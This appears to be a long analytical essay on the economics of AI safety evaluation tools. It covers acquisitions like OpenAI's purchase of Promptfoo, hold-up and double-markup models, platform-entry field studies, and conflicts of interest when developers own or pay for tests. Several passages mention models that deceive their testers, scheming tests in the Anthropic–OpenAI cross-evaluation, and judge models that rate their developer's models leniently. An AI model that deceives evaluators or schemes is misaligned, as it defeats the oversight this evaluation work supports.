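The condition on s reflects a trade-off. A purchase recovers the half of the buyer's gain that an independent toolmaker would have lost, but it gives up half of the gain of every rival that leaves. When all developers value the tool equally, a single departure cancels the advantage. The tool is then as good as the independent one, but one fewer developer uses it, so the total gain is 4 instead of 6.

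Goodfire reportedly stayed independent so that it could sell to several developers, which implies that it expected s to be low after a sale. Promptfoo's continued support for rival models suggests a higher s for its free scanner. But people who use the free scanner pay nothing, so s should count only customers whose payments help to fund the work.

#### Changing the assumptions

The two-thirds threshold does not depend on exactly how much it costs to improve the tool. As long as each improvement costs more than the last, the owner who earns more from a further improvement builds the better tool.

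The bargaining share matters more. If the tool's owner keeps a share b of each customer's gain instead of half, an independent toolmaker chooses a quality of bn, and a developer that owns the tool chooses 1 + bs(n − 1). With four developers and b = ¼, both choose a quality of 1 if every rival leaves, so the purchase improves the tool if even one rival stays. With b = ¾, the developer must keep 89% of its rivals as customers to match the independent toolmaker's quality, which means keeping all three. Purchases by developers therefore look best when toolmakers have little bargaining power.

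Developers may also gain different amounts from the tool. If the buyer gains as much as all its rivals combined, the purchase does not reduce the tool's quality, even if every rival stops using it. However, the owner may lose business when a better tool improves rivals' models. If there are four developers and the owner loses a third of what its rivals gain, it has no more incentive to invest than an independent toolmaker, even if every rival keeps using the tool.

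All these changes move the threshold, but a different assumption carries the result: that a developer who buys the tool can decide its quality. A developer can pay for more engineers and computing power. It cannot order people to have good ideas about how a model might deceive its testers. Suppose, as Hart and Moore do, that quality depends on effort that no contract can require, here the effort of the toolmaker's founders. As independent owners they choose n/2, as before. After the sale they need the new owner's consent to use the tool. They split the owner's gain two ways, and each rival's gain three ways with the owner and the rival. They choose

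e = ½ + s(n − 1)/3.

With four developers, that is 1.5 even if every rival stays, compared with 2 before the sale, so no value of s makes the purchase worthwhile for quality. A generous employment contract could reduce the loss, but only if it rewards results that both sides can measure. The case for a purchase therefore depends partly on whether the tool has lacked money or relies on a few inventive people. Promptfoo's founders gave resources and research access as reasons for selling, which suggests that the more favourable version of the example applies.

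The example is a poor fit for non-profits and government institutes. A toolmaker that gives its software away keeps none of its users' gain, so the formula predicts that it will invest nothing. Inspect and Petri exist because a public budget, donors or a developer paid for the work. For such tools, the size and security of the funding matter more than hold-up. The example also counts only developers' gains. A test that shows a model is dangerous may benefit the public even if the developer loses from it, and neither kind of owner in the example has a reason to invest for that benefit.

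### Several customers and limited supply

A toolmaker can supply its software to one more customer at almost no cost, but its expert testers have limited time. If they can test only two unreleased models in the month before three launches, one model has to wait.

Bolton and Whinston (1993), in *Incomplete Contracts, Vertical Integration, and Supply Assurance*, study firms that compete for inputs in limited supply. A firm that buys a supplier makes its own supply more secure, but may make other firms' supply less secure. They conclude that explaining a firm's boundaries requires looking at the whole network of suppliers and customers. A developer's purchase of a toolmaker can therefore make sense for both companies and still leave developers as a group worse off.

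When experts are scarce, the owner's models could go to the front of the queue even if rivals remain customers. The worked example leaves out this harm because it assumes that rivals either leave or keep getting the same tool as before. Rivals who expect to wait longer may invest less in preparing their models for the tool, or pay for a second supplier. The danger is greater for services like Goodfire's than for Promptfoo's scanner, which customers can run without asking anyone for time.

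Shared ownership would protect all the customers. Hart and Moore discuss an oil pipeline that serves many refineries, which are useless without it. If the refineries' investments matter and the pipeline operator's can be ignored, the refineries should share control of the pipeline, for example by voting. Oil companies do own pipelines in this way, and several developers could likewise own an evaluation tool jointly. But Hart and Moore assume that the pipeline has no capacity limit, and an evaluation tool needs new work for each generation of models, so its maker's investment can hardly be ignored.

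### Could a better contract solve the problem?

The theory assumes that the parties can do little in advance except decide who owns what. Maskin and Tirole (1999) objected that rational parties could do better with more sophisticated contracts. Parties who cannot describe a future product may still be able to foresee what it could be worth to each of them and design a contract around those values. In a related paper, they revisited Hart and Moore's result about complementary assets and showed that the parties could do better than under a single owner. The arrangements they consider include options to buy or sell ownership rights.

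An option to buy the tool itself shows how this might work. In the worked example with only one developer, the best tool has a quality of 1, is worth 1 and costs ½ to build. Under ordinary bargaining, the toolmaker keeps half the value and builds a tool of quality ½. If the contract instead lets the developer buy the finished tool at a price of 1, the developer will do so only if the quality is at least 1. This gives the toolmaker a reason to build the best tool, because it earns 1 and spends ½. The toolmaker can compensate the developer for the high price with a payment at signing.

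Hart and Moore replied that such contracts fail unless the parties can commit never to renegotiate, even if both later want to. Here, the developer could let the option lapse and then offer ½ for the finished tool. The toolmaker would accept because it has already spent its money. A toolmaker that expects this will build the tool of quality ½ after all.

The reply is convincing for a single sale, but a developer and a toolmaker may deal with each other for years. Reputation can then provide some of the protection that the contract can't, because a developer known for letting options lapse will find it harder to get the next tool built. Grossman and Hart analyse a one-time relationship. They acknowledge that repeated dealings can help to enforce informal agreements, but see no particular reason why this should favour either separate or common ownership. Paying for work as it proceeds also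 reduces the problem, because the toolmaker then has less money at risk when talks begin, though effort and ideas remain hard to pay for in this way.

Another objection, from Holmstrom (1999) in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, is that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, can explain why individuals own assets but not why firms do. When OpenAI buys a tool, ownership passes to a company whose managers divide money and people among many projects, not to an engineer who will improve the tool. The worked example ignores this by treating each developer as one person.

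### Two models of investment in AI safety

Two recent papers apply similar reasoning to AI. Both concern investment in making models safe, not in tools for testing them, so they are relevant to toolmakers only by analogy.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers one provider of a language model and several competing businesses that use it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In the basic version of the model, only the businesses bear the losses from such accidents. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies less serious errors that become rarer with more safety training.

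The events come in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, measured as data for safety training.
2. It bargains with each business separately over the fee for access to the model.
3. Each business decides how much further safety training to do for its own use.
4. The businesses choose how much to produce and compete for customers.

Each pair bargains by comparing what the two sides would earn with and without a deal, taking all other fees as given. The business will pay more for a safer model because accidents and its own safety training will cost it less. The fee gives the provider a reason to invest even though accidents do not harm it directly. But the provider has already paid for its investment when bargaining begins, and it keeps only part of the gain, depending on its bargaining power. It may therefore invest less than would maximise the industry's total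 profits.

The size of the shortfall depends partly on the provider's bargaining power, φ, and on how much less its data helps each business than the business's own data would. Tsoy describes the second factor with a number ρ between 0 and 1. If the businesses still do some safety training of their own and pay a fixed subscription on top of running costs, the provider invests φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) times the level that maximises industry profit. With φ = ½ and ρ = ½, chosen here for illustration, it invests a quarter of that level. Fees per unit of use reduce its investment further.

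The businesses would together be willing to pay for more safety, but they negotiate separately, and no single fee can bring about the joint investment. Customers of an evaluation tool would have the same difficulty funding it together. As in the worked example, the supplier invests more when it has more customers, because the same work benefits all of them. Tsoy assumes that the businesses compete with each other, so part of what each gains from a safer product comes at its competitors' expense, and they tend to invest more than is best for the industry as a whole.

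*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a "generalist" company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a "specialist" company that adapts it for one use. The regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to divide the revenue. The generalist invests next, followed by the specialist.

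In the simplest version, revenue rises with the safety of the final product, and each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds. The table below gives an illustrative example in which the companies split revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, and each company's cost equals the square of its contribution.

| Minimum safety level | Safety added by generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
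|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 for the generalist, 1.2 for the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without regulation, the generalist invests because a safer starting point leads to a safer final product and more revenue. A weak rule for the specialist removes that reason, because the specialist has to reach 0.9 anyway. The generalist saves its money and leaves all the work to the specialist, and the product ends up less safe than with no rule. Rules for both companies stop either from relying on the other, and in this example both earn more. The table uses a fixed division of revenue. Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the division once they know the rule, and still find that weak rules backfire in a wide range of settings.

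Tsoy finds no such effect. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level for either the provider or the businesses never lowers investment, although strict rules reduce profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simple cost function and its treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably explains much of the difference. In the earlier paper, the generalist receives a fixed share of revenue and gets nothing for making the specialist's compliance cheaper. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing, so it can charge the businesses for part of what a safer AI model saves them.

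Bargaining after the investment causes hold-up, but in this case it also preserves a reason to invest. A toolmaker could face a similar choice if a law required developers to test their models to a minimum standard. If it received a fixed share of a developer's revenue, it would earn nothing extra by making the required tests cheaper to run. It would keep part of that saving if the fee were negotiated on the finished tool, but it would again have to invest before knowing the price.

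## How does separate ownership affect price and quality?

Besides hold-up, which affects how much a toolmaker spends before its tool exists, ownership affects the price and quality of the finished tool. Two firms that sell complements separately tend to charge more in total than a single owner would, and under some conditions they also choose lower quality. But a single owner can hurt the independent firms that remain. Field studies of companies such as Amazon, Apple and Google find that independent firms sometimes cut back and sometimes do better than before.

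### Two margins on one purchase

In 1838, the French economist Augustin Cournot analysed the pricing of two firms that each had a monopoly on one component of a product. As *The Incentive for Vertical Integration* recounts, he showed that they would earn more as a single company, and that this company would charge less than the two firms' prices combined.

Suppose that customers buy a model and a testing tool only as a pair, and that supplying another pair costs nothing. If the total price is P, customers buy Q = 120 − P pairs. A single owner earns P × (120 − P), which is highest at P = 60. At that price, the owner sells 60 pairs and earns 3,600.

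If a developer instead sells the model for m and a toolmaker sells the tool for t, the developer earns m × (120 − m − t). Its best price is m = (120 − t)/2. Likewise, the toolmaker's best price is t = (120 − m)/2. Both conditions hold only if each charges 40. Customers then pay 80 for a pair and buy 40 pairs. Each seller earns 1,600, so their joint profit is 3,200.

The sellers would both earn more if each charged 30, but either could then gain by charging slightly more. If the toolmaker raised its price from 30 to 31, it would sell 59 tools instead of 60 and earn 1,829 instead of 1,800. The developer, still charging 30, would also lose a sale and earn 1,770. A single owner would weigh the toolmaker's gain of 29 against the developer's loss of 30 and leave the total price at 60.

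Customers lose 1,000 in total, compared with 400 for the sellers. They pay 20 more for each of the 40 pairs they still buy, which costs them 800. They also give up 20 pairs that were worth between 60 and 80 to them. At a price of 60, they would have gained an average of 10 on each of those pairs, or 200 in all. Economists call this problem a double markup.

The total price can rise further if the sellers set their prices in turn. In this example, a toolmaker that moves first charges 60, the developer responds with 30, and customers pay 90. But if competition from rival tools keeps the toolmaker's price down to 10, the developer charges 55 and customers pay 65. Joint profit is then 3,575, almost as much as a single owner would earn. A double markup is therefore serious only if both sellers can charge well above cost.

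### Fixed fees and bundles

The two companies can avoid the double markup without merging. The toolmaker could license its tool to the developer for a fixed annual fee, with no charge per customer. The developer would then sell the pair for 60 and earn 3,600 before paying the fee. Each company earned 1,600 when they sold separately, so any fee between 1,600 and 2,000 would leave both at least as well off. Customers would save 20 on each pair.

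Sharing the revenue from a bundle works less well if the developer has running costs, as AI developers do. Suppose that each pair costs the developer 20 in computing. A single owner would charge 70. A developer that splits revenue equally with the toolmaker would charge 80, because it keeps only half the revenue from each extra sale but pays the full computing cost. That is still less than the roughly 87 that two separate sellers would charge in total. If the developer paid the toolmaker a fixed fee instead, it would charge 70.

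However, a toolmaker paid a fixed fee earns nothing extra from improving the tool, at least until the contract comes up for renewal.

### Free, open-source and flat-fee tools

Petri, Inspect and the basic version of Promptfoo are free, so the toolmaker adds no margin. With a free tool, the developer in the example would charge 60 and keep the whole 3,600. Customers would pay the same price as they would under a single owner, even though the tool and the model still have separate owners. The developer would earn 2,000 more than when the toolmaker charges 40, which gives it a commercial reason to support free tools that it doesn't control.

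Even with a free licence, a Petri run costs money because someone has to pay for the use of the auditor, target and judge models. An evaluator who uses a Claude model to audit an OpenAI model pays both companies, and each price can include a margin, which creates a double markup on the test itself. This markup is probably modest, because evaluators can choose among several auditor models and testing is too small a part of developers' sales to influence their prices much. But a developer that audits its own model with another of its own models pays only for the computing. The same large test can therefore cost an outsider more than the developer, even if both use the same free software. Developers could remove this difference by giving evaluators free use of their models.

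When a developer hires an outside evaluator for a flat fee before a launch, the fee does not depend on how many people later use the model. A $1 million fee reduces the developer's profit by $1 million whatever the developer charges customers, so the fee gives it no reason to raise the model's price. If the fee is too high, the developer may order fewer tests.

The double markup matters most when a company pays for both the model and the testing tool by usage. If Promptfoo's enterprise customers paid this way, OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo could in principle have lowered their combined bill. But they could already download the free scanner, which limited what Promptfoo could charge for the paid version, so any saving was probably small.

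### Why separate sellers may choose lower quality

Economides (1999), in *Quality choice and vertical integration*, extended Cournot's comparison to quality, examining whether separate sellers choose a lower quality than a single owner would. He assumed that the quality of the whole product equals that of its weaker component. One of his examples is a long-distance telephone call, which passes over several companies' lines and sounds only as good as the worst of them. Under this assumption, separate sellers choose the same quality, because neither gains by paying for more than the other supplies.

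In his model, the firms first choose quality, q, and then set prices. Better quality raises their fixed costs but not the cost of serving another customer. Customers differ in how much they care about quality. A customer who gives quality a weight θ, between 0 and 1, gains θq − p from buying at price p.

If customers' weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single owner charges q/2, sells to half of the customers and earns q/4 per potential customer. Two separate sellers charge a total of 2q/3, sell to a third of the customers and together earn 2q/9 per potential customer. Each extra unit of quality therefore adds 0.25 to the single owner's revenue per potential customer and about 0.22 to the two sellers' combined revenue. The cost of quality is the same in both cases, so the single owner chooses more of it.

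The table shows the result if quality costs q²/72 for both components together. All money amounts except the price are averages over all potential customers.

| | One owner | Two separate sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 9 | 8 |
| Total price | 4.50 | 5.33 |
| Share of customers who buy | One half | One third |
| Sellers' joint profit | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| Customers' gain | 1.13 | 0.44 |

Customers of the separate sellers pay about 19% more for a product that is 11% worse, and their total gain falls by about 60%. Economides gives the price difference as 16% because he measures it against the higher price. He proves that separate sellers choose lower quality regardless of how customers' tastes are distributed. His proof that they also charge more assumes that the cost of quality rises steeply enough, as it does here.

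*Complementary goods creating and sharing value* considers separate firms that develop strict complements one after the other, such as a video-game console and its games. The firm that goes second can choose lower quality and still earn more than the first. A toolmaker often goes second, because it can't adapt a tool to a model's internals until the model exists.

The assumption about the weaker component fits telephone lines much better than models and tests. A strict test can be very useful on a mediocre model, and a company may need it more there than on a reliable one. Economides says his results still hold if a better component can slightly compensate for a worse one, but that does not cover cases where a worse model makes the test more valuable.

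His model also has only one seller of each component. He did not determine what would happen with competition, but warned that a company that owned both components might then lower the quality available to rivals or make its products incompatible with theirs.

### How an owner can squeeze independent makers

*Innovation, Rent Extraction, and Integration in Systems Markets* (Farrell and Katz, 2000) examines what happens when the only seller of a main product also makes its own version of a complement that several other firms make.

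In the basic model, all customers place the same value on quality. The makers of the complement invest, find out how good their products are and set their prices. The owner of the main product has no competitor and sets its price last, so it can charge customers all the value that remains after subtracting the complement's price.

In a simple example, a model is worth 100 to each customer when used with a basic tool. The best independent tool adds 30 to that value, the next best adds 10, and tools cost nothing to supply. The best toolmaker can charge 20, the difference in value between its tool and the next best, and the developer can charge 110 for the model. If the developer builds a tool that adds 25 and offers it free, the best toolmaker can charge only 5. The developer then raises the price of its model to 125, gaining 15 per customer. Customers still use the independent tool rather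 than the developer's, and still pay 130 in total.

Farrell and Katz call this an investment squeeze. An independent toolmaker that expects a squeeze will invest less. They illustrate the effect with two makers, each of which either makes a good complement, worth 1, or fails. In the version below, a maker must spend r² to succeed with probability r.

| | Both toolmakers independent | Developer owns one of them |
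|---|---|---|
| Chance that the purchased toolmaker succeeds | 33% (before purchase) | 50% |
| Chance that the other toolmaker succeeds | 33% | 25% |
| Chance that at least one succeeds | 56% | 63% |
| Total spending | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Expected value minus spending | 0.33 | 0.31 |

An independent toolmaker earns money only if it succeeds and its competitor fails, since two equally good tools drive the price down to cost. A developer that owns a toolmaker also gains when both succeed, because a cheap tool lets it charge more for the model. The developer therefore invests more in its tool, and the remaining independent toolmaker invests less. Buying the toolmaker raises the two companies' joint profit from 0.22 to 0.25, although total value minus spending falls slightly.

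That calculation counts only benefits that customers pay for. Here the purchase also makes a good tool more likely to exist, so if a good safety tool were worth more than a further 0.3 to the public, the higher chance of success would outweigh the extra spending. This argument against a purchase is weaker for safety tools than for ordinary software, if the developer's tool finds faults as well as an independent one would.

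The squeeze is more damaging if the owner can set the price of the main product first, because it can then take almost all the value of the two products together and leave the best independent maker with almost nothing. In the basic model, independent firms then have no reason to innovate. The effect is weaker if customers buy less when prices rise, because the owner then loses sales by charging too much.

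An owner can also threaten to deny an independent firm access to the main product unless the firm charges a low price. In Farrell and Katz's model, carrying out the threat is never profitable, because good complements let the owner charge more for the main product. The owner usually gains by helping independent firms, even when it competes with them. Farrell and Katz mention an exception outside the model, where a firm that makes a complement might later enter the main market. Few toolmakers could afford to train a frontier model, so developers have little reason to fear that toolmakers will do this.

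In a related model, however, Gilbert and Riordan find that the owner of an essential component may shut out a more efficient competitor if it can make the competitor's product work badly with the component and earns too little from selling the component. They also find that banning this behaviour can make society better or worse off. The condition about low earnings is relevant to outside testing, because a developer that gives evaluators cheap or free access loses little revenue by making that access slow or limited.

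### Field studies of platform owners

Owners of app stores and online marketplaces often start selling products that compete with those of the firms they host. This is the closest well-studied parallel to an AI developer that acquires or builds testing tools. Studies differ on whether the owner's entry harms independent firms.

#### When owners enter and when they hold back

*Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (Gawer and Henderson, 2007) examines the strategy of Intel, whose processors are more useful when other firms make good products to go with them. Intel believed it lacked the ability to enter all of these markets itself, so it needed many other firms to enter them. Those firms had good reason to fear that Intel would squeeze their profits once they had invested. Intel used its organisational structure and internal processes to make its promise of restraint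 more believable. The study explains why an owner might hold back, but it does not estimate how this affects other firms' prices or whether they exit the market.

Amazon, by contrast, began competing with some of the independent firms that sold on its site. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, tracked a large set of these firms' products and found that Amazon had started to sell 3% of them itself within ten months. It tended to choose products with higher sales and better reviews, and to avoid those that required more effort from the seller.

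Zhu and Liu then compared products that Amazon had begun selling itself with similar products that it had not. Amazon's entry increased demand and reduced shipping costs, but it discouraged the affected sellers from expanding on the site. Because Amazon chose which products to sell, the comparison is only as reliable as the researchers' matching of products. Zhu and Liu attribute the contrast with Intel to how much other firms must invest in one platform. Intel's partners need reassurance before they spend heavily on products that work only with Intel's technology, while many sellers can list an item on Amazon at little cost.

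#### Effects on effort

The threat of entry alone can change what independent firms do. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform‐owner entry and complementor responses*, studied Android app makers as the threat of Google entering their markets grew. The app makers reduced innovation on the affected apps and raised those apps' prices, but moved some of their innovation elsewhere. A summary of the study with the same title adds that the new areas may have been less profitable, but that fewer firms may have wasted effort on near-identical apps.

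Google's launch of its Photos app in 2015 seems to have had the opposite effect on effort. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer and colleagues, 2018) followed 6,620 apps and compared photography apps with similar apps that the launch did not affect. The launch made major updates to photography apps 9.6% more likely. Foerderer and colleagues attribute this to greater consumer interest in these apps rather than to developers racing to compete with Google. Larger and more diversified firms responded most.

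These results can both be true, because a popular launch may bring in many new customers, while the threat of entry brings in none. But Jamison, Tęcza and Wang found in *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* (2023) that new Google apps reduced the number of people using independent developers' apps, while Apple's entry helped independent developers and encouraged innovation. A later version, *App Store Marketplace Competition* (2023), reports the same contrast. Update frequency and user numbers are also different measures, since a firm that is losing users may update its app more often to win them back.

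How a firm responds to competition from a platform owner can depend on how specialised the firm is. *Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi, 2024) studied Apple's release of its Files app. Generalist firms, which can change direction easily, were more likely to shift effort away from Apple's platform, while specialists concentrated their effort on it.

#### Effects on prices and exit

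*Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026), a working paper, is the broadest recent study. It covers 23 occasions between 2016 and 2021 when Apple entered markets in its own App Store. Leyden compared iPhone apps with similar Android apps for nine months before and after each entry, using a language model to judge similarity from the apps' descriptions.

The average price of existing iPhone apps rose by $0.70, from a base of $0.81. Most of this increase came from free apps that started to charge. The share of free apps fell by nearly 10 percentage points. Apps that already charged did not raise their prices by a statistically significant amount. Firms also updated their apps about as often as before.

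How Apple entered the market made a large difference. When Apple built a feature into the phone's operating system, prices rose by $1.17 and the share of free apps fell by 16.5 percentage points. When Apple released a separate app, the changes were $0.15 and 1.6 points. Leyden suggests that independent firms have to change their products or business models more in response to a built-in feature because users already have it, whereas they can ignore a separate app.

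Across seven outcomes, 68% of Leyden's estimates for individual markets were not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence that there was no harm than it may seem, because some markets were so small that real effects could easily go undetected. The radio app market, for example, contained three iPhone apps and four Android apps. Ratings also fell sharply for apps very similar to Apple's, a drop that an average over the whole market can hide.

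Leyden found no clear change in the number of firms that entered or left. But an abandoned app can stay in the store at little cost, so exit is a poor measure of whether developers still work on their apps. The same is true of open-source evaluation tools, which people can download long after their developers stop maintaining them.

Evidence from China is more favourable to independent sellers. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on JD.com, an online retailer that also hosts other sellers. After JD.com introduced competing products, those sellers raised their prices by 1.2% on average and sold 4.8% more. The increase in both suggests that demand grew, much as it did for photography apps, and that JD.com did not drive its competitors out.

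### Which findings apply to AI safety tools?

People who buy from app makers and online sellers want the products to work well, but a developer that pays for a safety test may prefer an easy one. In that case, "quality" in Economides' sense means whatever makes the test attractive to the developer, and joint ownership could make the test more convenient without making it stricter. His result is more relevant to tools that a developer uses during training, when it has good reason to look for faults.

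The public also has a larger stake in these tools than in photography apps. In Cournot's example, a customer who finds the pair too expensive buys nothing, but a company can buy the model and skip the test. A high price for the tool may therefore reduce testing much more than it reduces use of the model, and people outside the company bear part of the risk. The customers' loss of 1,000 in the example would not include that harm.

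Makers of tools for unreleased frontier models have only a few possible customers. The double markup is easier to avoid in this market because a few large companies can negotiate fixed fees. But a squeeze is more dangerous, since a toolmaker with four customers can lose a quarter of its market when one of them starts using its own tool. A maker of application scanners is less exposed because it can sell to thousands of businesses.

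Nearly all the field evidence concerns owners that launched competing products, whereas OpenAI bought Promptfoo. A purchase pays the toolmaker's founders and investors, and the hope of a sale may encourage others to start similar companies. The field studies therefore provide little evidence about the firm that a developer buys. They are more relevant to the toolmakers that competed with it, which now face a rival tool owned by a model developer.

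| Finding | Does it apply to safety tools? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sellers charge more in total (Cournot) | Only to a limited extent | Many tools are free, and developers can pay outside evaluators a flat fee |
| Separate sellers choose lower quality (Economides) | Mainly for tools used in training | The payer must want a strict test, and a weak model does not make the test less useful |
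| An owner can squeeze independent makers (Farrell and Katz) | Yes for scanners tied to one developer's platform, less for tools that test many models | Customers can choose among several developers, so none has a full monopoly |
| Intel reassured firms that feared a squeeze (Gawer and Henderson) | Yes for tools built around one model's internals | The toolmaker must invest heavily in work that has few other buyers |
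| Amazon entered successful markets, and sellers stopped expanding (Zhu and Liu) | Partly | Popular tools attract buyers too, but a purchase pays the toolmaker |
| The threat of entry reduced effort and raised prices (Wen and Zhu) | Probably for effort, less for prices | Developers can build their own tests at any time, but free tools limit what others can charge |
| Google Photos led to more updates of other apps (Foerderer and colleagues) | Possibly for scanners, hardly for tests of unreleased frontier models | New attention can bring in more businesses, but not more frontier developers |
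| Built-in features led more free apps to start charging (Leyden) | Partly | A scanner inside a developer's platform is similar, but released open-source versions stay free |

The shift of effort that Wen and Zhu found could help or harm safety testing. If developers already have good tools for finding prompt injection, independent toolmakers might do more good working on something else. But if toolmakers also left areas such as sabotage or dangerous biology because developers had their own tests, outsiders would have fewer ways to check the developers' results. That loss of variety could leave a fault in a frontier model undetected, even though a similar loss among photography apps saves money.

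## Can a test be trusted if the tested company owns it or pays for it?

A developer that owns or pays for a test gains when its model does well. Studies of pollution audits and bond ratings have found that testers are more lenient when the tested company pays them. There is less evidence from AI, and it is more mixed. A result isn't necessarily wrong because the developer owns or paid for the test, and for some tests nobody else has the knowledge or access to do the work.

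### Who gains from an easy test

A developer wants strict tests while it can still fix a model, but it wants good scores once outsiders will see them. For this reason, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues worry most about companies' own evaluations when governments rely on them to make rules (*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Oxford Martin School memo). They add that the danger depends on how serious the risk is and whether outsiders can check the result.

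A developer can get a flattering result without falsifying anything. It can stop trying new prompts once the score looks reassuring, or publish only the tests that went well. If a model has an even chance of looking safe on each of five independent tests, it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of looking safe on at least one. A developer that sees all five results before choosing which to publish would then nearly always have a good one to report.

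Hiring an outside evaluator replaces this conflict with another, because the evaluator may be lenient to keep the developer's business. Suppose an evaluator expects future profits of $2 million from each of four developers. If it reports that a model failed, the chance of losing that model's developer as a customer rises by 30 percentage points, which costs the evaluator $0.6 million on average. If it passes the model and someone exposes the mistake, it loses all four customers and $8 million. Leniency is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 7.5%. For an evaluator with a single customer, the threshold is 30%.

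The example assumes that developers would abandon an evaluator known to be lenient. Developers that want an easy pass might keep using it, and members of the public who would prefer a strict evaluator are not its customers. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators could start "rubber-stamping" to keep developers' favour.

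An evaluator can depend on a developer without receiving a fee. METR takes no payment from developers, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR has acknowledged having a reason to stay on cordial terms with them, because it works with unreleased models and uses developers' products without paying the full computing cost.

Developers also have good reasons to test their own models. Their staff know how they trained the model, which helps them find out what it can do. They can also test unfinished versions long before an outsider sees one and act on the results immediately. Thurnherr and colleagues list expertise and low cost as the main advantages of evaluations that companies build themselves. The Frontier Model Forum values outside assessments for confirming a developer's claims and adding independent methods to the developer's internal work.

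Much of this case holds even if developers are biased. A slightly lenient test halfway through training can find faults that an outsider would otherwise find only in the finished model. But this doesn't mean anyone else should rely on the developer's result alone.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on who should hire a tester comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which each plant chose and paid itself. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year randomised trial of a different system. Of the 473 plants in the trial, 240 kept the old arrangement and 233 had new rules:

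- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gas, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors had often reported values just under the limit. Under the new rules, they were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules.

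Plants in the second group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The largest polluters made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely.

Since the same firms gave different answers under different rules, lack of skill or equipment can't explain the false reports. Moving an AI evaluation tool to an independent owner may therefore achieve little if the tested developer still chooses and pays whoever uses it. However, the trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A central fund to pay AI evaluators might do much less than the Gujarat reform if nobody repeated the evaluators' tests.

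Checking an evaluator's work is also harder in AI. A chimney's emissions can be measured again and compared with a legal limit. No comparable limit exists for deception by a model, and repeating a test on an unreleased model requires the developer's permission. A repeat test would catch an evaluator who misreported a score, but not one who chose easy questions. Random assignment also requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Freedman told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI, and a group that specialises in biology can't replace one that studies deception.

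### Who pays for bond ratings?

A study of credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched.

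When investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging borrowers, its ratings rose to the same level as Moody's. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was greater. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern.

The study suggests that payment can influence even large, long-established rating agencies with a reputation to protect, though it was not a randomised trial and a higher rating is not always less accurate. AI evaluators may feel more pressure because they have only a handful of frontier developers as customers, while a rating agency has many borrowers.

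Companies that buy AI models could in theory pay for safety evaluations, as investors once paid for credit ratings. Rating agencies later switched to charging bond issuers, and one common explanation is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying. Published safety evaluations have the same problem, because buyers can read them without contributing.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

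In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that the safeguards would not interfere with the tests. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially their willingness to help with misuse.

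OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following a system's standing instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them, but did less well against jailbreaks. On tests of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal, the models did especially well or especially badly depending on the test.

Claude did not come clearly first in Anthropic's tests, as it should have if owners' tests simply flattered their own models. But each company knew that the other would publish too, which gave both a reason to be fair or at least polite. The models were also already on sale, so neither company was risking a launch. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about how strictly a developer tests its own model just before release.

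With comparable tests, the same design could measure an owner's advantage. Suppose that on A's test, A's model scores 80 and B's scores 70, while on B's test, B's model scores 78 and A's scores 72. Each model leads on its owner's test, A's by 10 points and B's by 6. The average lead, 8 points, is the home advantage, and without it A's model would lead by 2 points on either test. This advantage can arise without dishonesty, because developers tend to train their models to do well on whatever they measure.

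### Judges from the same family

A developer can affect the results of a test it neither owns nor pays for, because many tools use a developer's model as the judge. In the first Petri trial, GPT-5 rated OpenAI models less harshly than the other judges did, but one case doesn't establish a pattern.

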